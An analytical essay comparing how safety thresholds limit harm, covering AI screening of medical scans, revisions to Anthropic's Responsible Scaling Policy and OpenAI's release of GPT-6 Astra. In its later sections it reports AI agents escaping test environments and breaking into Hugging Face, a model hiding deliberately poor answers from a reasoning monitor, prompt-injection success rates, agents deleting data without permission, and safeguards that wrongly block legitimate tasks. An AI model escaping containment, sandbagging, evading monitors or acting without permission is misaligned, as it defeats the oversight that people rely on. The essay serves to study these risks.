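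Total errors can rise even if the rules stay the same. Suppose hospitals use a program on 100,000 scans a year, all of which contain something a doctor should find, and it misreads 2% of them, or 2,000 scans. A better version misreads only 0.5%, but hospitals use it on a million such scans a year. Errors rise to 5,000 because use has grown tenfold while the error rate has fallen only fourfold.

The program makes 4,500 of those errors on the additional 900,000 scans. Whether patients are worse off depends on what would otherwise have happened to those scans.

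| Without the program, the additional scans would have gone | Findings missed without it | Findings missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unread | 900,000 | 4,500 |
| To clinicians who misread 2% | 18,000 | 4,500 |
| To clinicians who misread 0.3% | 2,700 | 4,500 |

The program does more harm only in the last case, and a long wait for those excellent clinicians could reverse even that. If the wait harmed another 1% of patients, the total without the program would be 11,700. The objection from benefits is much stronger here than for airstrikes, because leaving a disease undetected is itself a harm.

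Screening healthy people changes the calculation because most of their scans show no disease. If 1% of a million scans show a disease and the program misses 0.5% of those, it misses 50. If it also raises a false alarm for 1.5% of the other 990,000 people, 14,850 of them will worry needlessly, and some will have an unnecessary biopsy. Those who would not otherwise have been scanned would have had no false alarm, so this part of the harm is additional.

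### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on actual patients comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists, the standard practice in Sweden. The full results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues).

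Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

The two results differ less than they appear to. The detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For it to rise from 73.8% to 80.5% while interval cancers fall by only 12%, screening must have found about 29% more cancers in the AI group. Some of the additional cancers were probably dangerous tumours caught early. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused problems, in which case diagnosis and treatment harmed the women who had them. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish the two kinds.

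The trial compared groups of similar size, so it measures harm per woman and can't show how total harm would change if screening expanded. Interim results showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work. If a health service used all of that time to screen more women, the same staff could cover about 79% more. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the number of false alarms would also rise by about 79%, while some women who had not been screened before would be diagnosed earlier.

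The result also comes from one AI system in one national programme. It may not hold for the hundreds of other products on sale, or in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

### Recalls and reports of harm

Recall data cover many more products but contain less information about patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. Around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they mainly affected products without reported clinical validation.

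This suggests that checks before sale miss problems that soon appear in use. Recall counts don't measure total harm, though. A recall may be a software update for a fault that hurt nobody, and a program that misses tumours without anyone noticing may never be recalled. The study also lacks data on how many scans each product had read, so a widely used program with three recalls may be safer per patient than a rarely used one with none.

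Regulators sometimes look at a whole type of device. In 2018, the FDA added up the recalls and reports for every program that marked suspicious areas. It can also order manufacturers of class II devices to conduct surveillance studies in certain circumstances. But a count of reports includes only the problems that someone noticed and submitted. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, from Becker's Hospital Review, lists the limits of post-sale monitoring among the agency's reasons for keeping its pre-sale checks.

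The European reform would loosen monitoring in some ways and strengthen it in others. Manufacturers would submit fewer periodic safety reports and have 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. But the European Medicines Agency would take on a new role helping national authorities coordinate their work on incidents and products already on sale, according to a European Parliament summary.

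The American College of Radiology came closest to proposing a count of errors across products. AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition* reports that the college wanted any exemption to require more direct FDA oversight of the exempted devices and continuing participation in an outside registry. A registry that matched each program's output with later biopsies and diagnoses could count missed tumours and false alarms for a whole type of software, at least in the hospitals that took part. Because these were conditions on the exemption, they had no effect once the FDA refused it.

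## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, the first policy of its kind. Anthropic wrote the limits on its own releases and judges for itself whether it has met them, whereas medical regulators decide whether a manufacturer may sell its product. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

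The policy originally tied each increase in capability to stronger safeguards and implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not provide them. In February 2026, the company withdrew that commitment. It also redefined several thresholds, including one that it was struggling to show its newest model had not reached.

### How the original policy worked

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic did not quantify "acceptable". Instead, it relied on capability thresholds, each matched with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

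ASL-2 applied to every model at first. It included rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests, and enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added stronger defences against the misuse of a model for weapons and against the theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by criminals or other non-state attackers. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined and hoped to define them later.

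Anthropic fully tested a new model if it was notably more capable than the last one tested, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. If the company could not show that the model was well below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold and apply stricter safeguards.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 on this basis, without being certain that any model had passed the threshold. Capability gains had led to stricter rules, as a capability threshold intends. But version 2.2 of the policy, issued the same month, made ASL-3 easier to meet by no longer requiring Anthropic to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that would-be weapon makers were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to get its weights from one of the few employees able to steal them. That is plausible,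 but the company relaxed the standard just as it first had to comply with it.

### Three versions compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. A higher capability threshold is a looser rule because models can become more capable before they reach it.

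| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | If required safeguards are missing | Only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or rivals have strong safeguards | As in 3.0, but Anthropic may also choose to pause in other cases |
| Weapons help for people with basic training | Any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | As in 3.0 |
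| Weapons help for expert teams | Substantial help for a state programme | Significant help with weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Replacing scarce experts, for weapons at least as bad as COVID-19 |
| Automated AI research | Replacing an entry-level researcher; a higher threshold for doubling the pace of progress | Doubling the pace of progress | Replacing all researchers, or doubling the pace with further acceleration likely |

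### The pause commitment

Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 policy had allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and that the second version broadened it. The pause was therefore conditional long before 2026, but many readers took it as binding, and Williams and Freund fault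 Anthropic for not correcting them.

Version 3.0 kept a duty to delay only for "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated research, and only in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic must delay until its own are as good.

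The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy leaves out the most likely situation, a close rival with weaker safeguards. In that situation, Anthropic has no duty to delay. It clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and in version 3.4 it promises to "strongly consider" doing so, but neither statement restores the duty.

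### The thresholds for biological weapons

The lower weapons threshold changed little between versions 2.2 and 3.0. In version 2.2, it covered a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and required "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Both changes make the threshold harder to meet, but Anthropic promises to keep the ASL-3 protections it already has for this risk.

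The upper threshold changed more. In version 2.2, a model crossed it by giving substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic defined such help as enabling people with the skills of new biology PhDs to approach the level of a world-class bioweapons team. Version 3.0 covered groups smaller than states but required potential damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Mowshowitz called this "a super high threshold".

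Anthropic revised the threshold again in May 2026. It now covers more weapons, because the potential damage need only be "comparable to or worse than" that of COVID-19. But the model must also "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. With its help, a well-funded team must be able to design and deploy the weapon without any of the few hundred leading specialists. A model that halved the time such a specialist needed might have crossed the version 3.0 threshold but would not cross the current one. Judging whether the threshold is higher overall requires knowing which models would meet each condition.

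Crossing the threshold now has clearly lighter consequences. In 2025, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4, which it had not yet defined. It now promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses, along with policy recommendations for governments. It has moved security against well-resourced attackers to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone.

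### The threshold for automated AI research

Version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model crossed the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate" the job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The company then needed ASL-3 security and a written case that it had made the risk from models pursuing harmful goals acceptably low.

The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, concerned the speed of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in methods, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, fitting two years' growth into one year would mean a $35^2 = 1{,}225$-fold increase, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

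On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in its log of policy updates that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 in version 3.0 of the policy. The only threshold left was essentially AI R&D-5, for a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

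Anthropic has since adjusted the wording twice. In April it specified that AI must double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Because research also depends on computing power, a company whose researchers became twice as productive might progress only 30% faster.

The July version added a second way for models to cross the threshold, which is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also narrowed the speed test. Progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate without significant AI help, automation must plausibly explain much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely.

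Suppose the rate of progress would have halved without AI, but AI tools keep it at its old level. AI has then doubled the pace of research, but the models have not crossed the threshold. Anthropic defines the threshold this way because it wants to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and a steady pace might continue without speeding up. The definition fits that purpose, but it does not cover a long period in which AI does much of a company's research without doubling overall progress. Mowshowitz wanted an intermediate threshold, and Anthropic accepts that earlier or more easily measured ones may be sensible.

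This clause loosened the most clearly of the three. A model counts as "highly capable" only once it crosses the threshold, so a higher threshold also postpones the duty to delay and one of the triggers for mandatory outside review.

The practical loss may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic had already promised to report on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and its newer reports cover similar topics. But when a model reaches the lower threshold, Anthropic no longer has to show that the risk is acceptable.

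### Why Anthropic changed the policy

The main reason was a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what every developer does, but the old policy limited the risk from Anthropic's models regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic argued that if it paused and others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

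In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also described practical problems. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The research organisation RAND had described its own highest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

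Another reason Anthropic gave, according to Williams and Freund, was that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Koessler and colleagues had warned of a similar problem with risk estimates.

These arguments support dropping the pause better than they support raising the thresholds. A company can refuse to pause unilaterally and still announce when its models cross the original thresholds. If crossing a threshold no longer triggered a pause, the company would also have less reason to hide it.

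### Criticism and replies

Mowshowitz objects that nothing in version 3.0 stops Anthropic from releasing a finished model: "You can just release things." The new policy mostly calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, instead of naming safeguards as the old one did. Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong, and a company that badly wants to release a model can probably persuade itself that it is.

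He also reports other commentators' objections. Aysja, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argued that if Anthropic does not trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in self-governance has failed. Peter Wildeford thought the experiment would largely have failed if Anthropic, while in the lead, did not follow the rules it recommends to everyone else.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, acknowledged that moving away from an implied commitment to pause was the biggest change. He defended it partly by arguing that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Critics reply that if only regulation can solve a collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it than the company has. Williams and Freund agree on this point.

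On the whole, though, Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably. If Anthropic had kept the commitment, it would have had to pause and fall behind, or use the exception in the footnote and argue that its added risk was small even when it was not. They preferred an honest statement of what it would do. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match better ones that a rival introduces at similar cost. But where Anthropic once assumed strong future safeguards that it might lower if others did not adopt them, it now assumes weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do.

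They also worry that the many other companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's might now drop their own promises to pause without adding the new reports.

The timing of the changes supports the complaint that the limit weakened as models approached it, but does not establish why. A company would rewrite a threshold when a model came close if it wanted to avoid an expensive duty, but also if it had discovered that the threshold was badly worded, since ambiguities matter little while every model is far below it. The direction of the changes is better evidence of the reason. If Anthropic had only been correcting errors, some thresholds should have become lower. The amount of damage required to meet the threshold for advanced biological weapons did fall in May 2026, but most of the other changes to these thresholds made them harder to cross.

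Anthropic has since slowed some work even though no clause required it to. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing reinforcement learning, one kind of training, to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. A company can therefore act cautiously without a binding threshold, but it alone decides when to slow down and for how long.

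### Marginal risk and its baseline

The footnote in version 2.2 relied on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. The current policy lets Anthropic use marginal risk to justify continuing when the risk from the whole industry is high. Anthropic says this argument takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

The case for this measure is that it shows how much one company's decision changes the total risk. Suppose a rival's unguarded model already creates a risk of 100 units, and releasing a second, equally capable model would raise the total to only 105, because most attackers could use either. If the second company holds its model back, society avoids 5 units of risk and loses all the model's benefits. Measured alone, the model would have a risk of 100, which greatly overstates the risk that withholding it would prevent.

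The same figures show the weakness. Once both models are available, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would reduce the risk by only 5. Their marginal risks add up to 10, but together the models create a risk of 105. Neither company's marginal risk includes the other 95 units. Both would have to withdraw their models to remove that risk, which is the collective action problem that Anthropic describes.

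Risk can also build up when the baseline moves with each release, as in the earlier example of ten models, and it compounds if the allowance is a percentage. Suppose each new model may raise the existing risk by at most 10%. If three companies each release four models a year and each model uses the full allowance, the risk is about 3.1 times its original level after one year and 9.8 times after two, even though all 24 releases pass. If regulators had instead limited the total to twice the original risk, the eighth release would have failed.

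Anthropic's weapons thresholds compare a model with a fixed baseline, so the comparison does not become easier to pass when rivals release more capable models. Version 2.2 compared what novices could do with a model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The current threshold for advanced weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Anthropic uses a moving baseline later, when it decides whether to go ahead despite a high risk.

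The policy puts some conditions on that decision. Anthropic must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, must both approve the report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the industry's total. These conditions make Anthropic's reasoning visible but do not limit how often the company can use that reasoning.

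### The Risk Reports

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They cover every model it offers to the public and some that it uses only internally. For each kind of threat, the company must estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

This is closer to a limit on total risk than a test of one model is, because it assesses the risks of many models together. However, the policy sets no numerical maximum for overall risk and no rating at which Anthropic must stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky saw an advantage in reports that cannot block a release, because the people who write them have less reason to hide bad news.

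Anthropic published the first *Risk Report*, for February 2026, together with version 3.0 of the policy. The second, for August 2026, bases much of its case on verbal probabilities. For example, it calls severe misalignment that is both widespread and undetected "very unlikely". A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

The headline ratings are also expressed in words. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, reports that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for simpler chemical and biological weapons also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because models had reached the top of the company's best tests.

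Ratings such as "low" are hard to add up. If "low" meant anything below 1% a year, the chance that at least one of four independent threats rated "low" occurs could be just under 4% a year. If five companies each had four such threats, the chance could be about 18%. Every company could accurately describe its own risks as low, and no report would include the total.

The reports contain information that a test of one model would probably leave out. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report discloses an instance of AI agents working unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. But Anthropic chooses its own methods and what to withhold from the public, which Williams and Freund described as "grading its own homework".

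### METR's reviews

Outside review could partly correct that. The policy requires it only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and withholds information that matters for judging the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. Anthropic has nevertheless had METR, the non-profit evaluator that first proposed responsible scaling policies, review several sections. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

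In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report's section on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

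If the main protection is that models have limited capabilities, the risk will grow as they improve unless safeguards improve too. A report can therefore be right about current models and still give little reason to trust its methods for later ones.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Examples missing from the public report led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

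METR had more access when it examined automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a capability threshold is only a proxy for risk.

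Outsiders cannot easily check either finding. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

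## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic raised several of its thresholds as its models approached them, but OpenAI barely changed the wording of its top threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed that threshold, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed this because it permits the release of even the most dangerous class of model if the safeguards are good enough.

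### Severe harm and the two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, covers only risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the three kinds of capability it tracks. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it creates a new route "with no ready precedent".

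| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training to make known weapons | Helps an expert to create a highly dangerous new one, or completes the engineering without people |
| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Develops working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
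| AI self-improvement | Is worth a mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A zero-day exploit is a method of attack that uses a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which tends to exclude damage that builds up slowly. It removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because the risks did not fit its criteria. Large numbers of smaller attacks are harder to classify. If 2,000 cyberattacks each cost $100 million, they would do $200 billion of damage, although each would fall far short of severe harm. OpenAI set the High cyber threshold partly because AI could increase the volume of existing attacks, but the threshold concerns what a single model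 can do and sets no limit on the number of attacks or their total cost.

### What each version required

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, rated risks as Low, Medium, High or Critical. Testers rated a model before and after safeguards, and the second rating determined what OpenAI could do with it. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

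| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a High model | Allowed | Allowed with suitable security |
| Releasing a High model | Only if safeguards reduce the rating to Medium | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Developing a Critical model | Only if safeguards reduce the rating to High | Not until OpenAI has specified safeguards for Critical models, and then only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
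| Releasing a Critical model | Only if safeguards reduce the rating to Medium | Same test as for High |

The change was smaller than Fortune's summary suggests. Because the 2023 rating accounted for safeguards, OpenAI could already release a model with High capabilities if the safeguards brought its rating down to Medium. Testers checked this by repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model. OpenAI abandoned this method in 2025 and called it flawed. A model that refuses to answer test questions gets a low score, even if an attacker could easily trick it into answering.

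Under the second version, the test is instead whether the safeguards work well enough. This is a better test, but OpenAI never quantified "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's early assessment, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

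An internal Safety Advisory Group, appointed by OpenAI's leaders, assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This marginal-risk exception is similar to Anthropic's.

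### From suspicion to release

*OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environments at least three times in the weeks before August 2026. In one escape, agents taking a cyberattack test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, which was still in development, was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it secured its systems.

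On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitored all use of the model as an agent.

On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) while its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, a change that Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called a rewrite. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August.

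OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra publicly on 3 September, but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend this work to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold was strong but not conclusive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts asked the model to attack a widely used browser and gave it no technical guidance. After 29 hours, Astra had built a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find and exploit a flaw that gave an ordinary user greater control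 of a hardened operating system.

However, the threshold requires attacks on "many" hardened systems. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra produced zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but that none succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI could therefore have argued that Astra fell just short of it.

OpenAI's decision to do the opposite is evidence of good faith. Anthropic, by contrast, removed a research threshold two weeks after admitting that the threshold was becoming difficult to rule out. But OpenAI gave up less by its decision than it would have under a rule against releasing Critical models, which may have made it easier to be candid.

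### The missing standard for Critical models

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards and security such a model needed. It described security controls only for High models, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level.

Astra reached that level first. OpenAI released the model 16 days after promising to revise the framework, and the accompanying documents still relied on the existing version. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, is a separate document about complying with new laws. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework, so what the revision would change is not yet known.

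OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new requirements and let other work continue. Read strictly, the instruction to halt required the company to stop all development until a Critical standard existed. On a looser reading, OpenAI complied because the requirements it wrote in August were that standard. They included stronger isolation from the internet, encryption of the model's weights and tests of its behaviour before staff could use it.

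Outsiders can see many of these measures, but they can't compare them with a standard published in advance, because OpenAI had left the standard for Critical models to be decided later. The full report on Astra's safeguards is internal, partly because some of its details could help attackers.

### Delay, restrictions and monitoring

The delay is the hardest effect to measure. OpenAI said it had held back parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, but it gave no original release date. The two-week training pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face and would probably have happened without any threshold. The pause of 7 August is easier to attribute to the threshold, because OpenAI announced the pause and its finding about Astra together.

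In OpenAI's own tests of the restrictions on cyber functions, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits from users without Daybreak Blue access and 92% from users with it. These exploits demonstrate that a flaw is real, and security researchers use them to decide which flaws to fix first, so the restrictions also impede legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may wrongly block tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

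Automated monitors examine the model's internal activity, written reasoning and actions, and alert staff if an agent seems to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running the model) that it covers. Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine", which is too high if some of the company's computing is unmonitored. For example, if monitored inference made up half of all computing, monitoring would add 10% to the total.

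The threshold accounts for only part of that cost. OpenAI required the same monitoring for training and tests with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated only High. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all inference with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that similar monitoring continues when the public uses Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

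The monitoring system runs alongside the agent, so the agent may complete a harmful action before the system intervenes. The system also cannot automatically pause some requests made through OpenAI's API, though it can monitor them.

### Did the framework work?

OpenAI describes the framework as a guide to what the company should do as dangerous capabilities emerge. By that measure it worked, because the company noticed a dangerous capability before release, paused some work, restricted access and paid for more monitoring. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". Advanced cyber capabilities can also help defenders find and fix flaws, so a ban on release would also have had drawbacks.

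Reaching the top threshold, Critical, did not rule out releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose which safeguards a model at that level needed, tested many of them itself and judged them sufficient. Outside experts also tested the model and tried to defeat its safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders decided to release it.

The framework also has no cyber threshold above Critical, which Astra has crossed. Capabilities will probably keep improving, but a later model that finds ten times as many flaws as Astra will still be Critical. No further threshold will automatically make the rules stricter, so any tightening will depend on OpenAI's judgement of what is "sufficient".

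Some safeguards may also become less reliable as models improve. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to answer questions badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning detected less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But a company that relies partly on monitoring to justify a release needs monitors that can still detect problems in its newer models.

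On balance, the threshold triggered precautions but did not limit the remaining risk. OpenAI took costly measures that it might otherwise have skipped or postponed. But it published no figure for judging whether those measures were enough, so nobody outside the company can say what result would have prevented the release.

### How failures grow with use

Even excellent safeguards let through more harm if people use a model more. Suppose one harmful request in 100,000 gets past them. The table compares these safeguards with ones that are ten times better.

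| Harmful requests | Failures at 1 in 100,000 | Failures at 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 1 |
| 10 million | 100 | 10 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 100 |

As in aviation, a limit on the failure rate does not limit the total number of failures. If harmful requests increase a hundredfold while safeguards fail a tenth as often, failures rise tenfold.

Most failures would not lead to severe harm. OpenAI argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need tailored help at many stages, so one leaked answer matters less than a series of them. But severe harm still becomes more likely as failures add up. If one leaked answer in 10,000 led to severe harm, the risk would be about 0.1% after 10 leaked answers and almost 10% after 1,000.

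Attackers can also try repeatedly. Gray Swan, a security testing company, measured how often hidden instructions in files or web pages could take control of an agent. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 53 attempts against Astra to match the success rate of 15 attempts against Sol. Real attempts are not independent, since some weaknesses are much easier to exploit than others, but the calculation shows how repeated attempts can offset Astra's improvement.

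Heavier use could also increase harm that nobody requested, even if the rate per task falls. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, simulated how Astra and Sol would each continue them, and used a monitor to flag actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Astra received 34 serious flags, or 0.063% of tasks, and Sol received 73, or 0.135%. If those rates held in use, Astra would receive more serious flags in total than Sol once people gave it more than about 2.1 times as many tasks.

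OpenAI warns against applying these rates directly to public use. Its staff's tasks may not resemble those of customers, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulations, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the improvement is more trustworthy than either model's rate.

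The system card reports rates on test sets and counts from simulations. OpenAI first published the card on release day, so it could not have included totals from public use, but it could have included forecasts of them. Many of the tests use deliberately difficult requests, so multiplying their failure rates by the number of users would give a misleading total. To estimate how many harmful requests get through, outsiders would need to know how many such requests people make and how often the safeguards fail on them.

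OpenAI's framework looks beyond single requests. Its Safeguards Reports must assess the remaining risk of each deployment, which should include all expected use. For Astra, the company considered whole cyberattack campaigns as well as individual answers, and recognised that someone could combine harmless-looking steps across several accounts. This is broader than a limit on one answer, but it is still not a limit on total risk.

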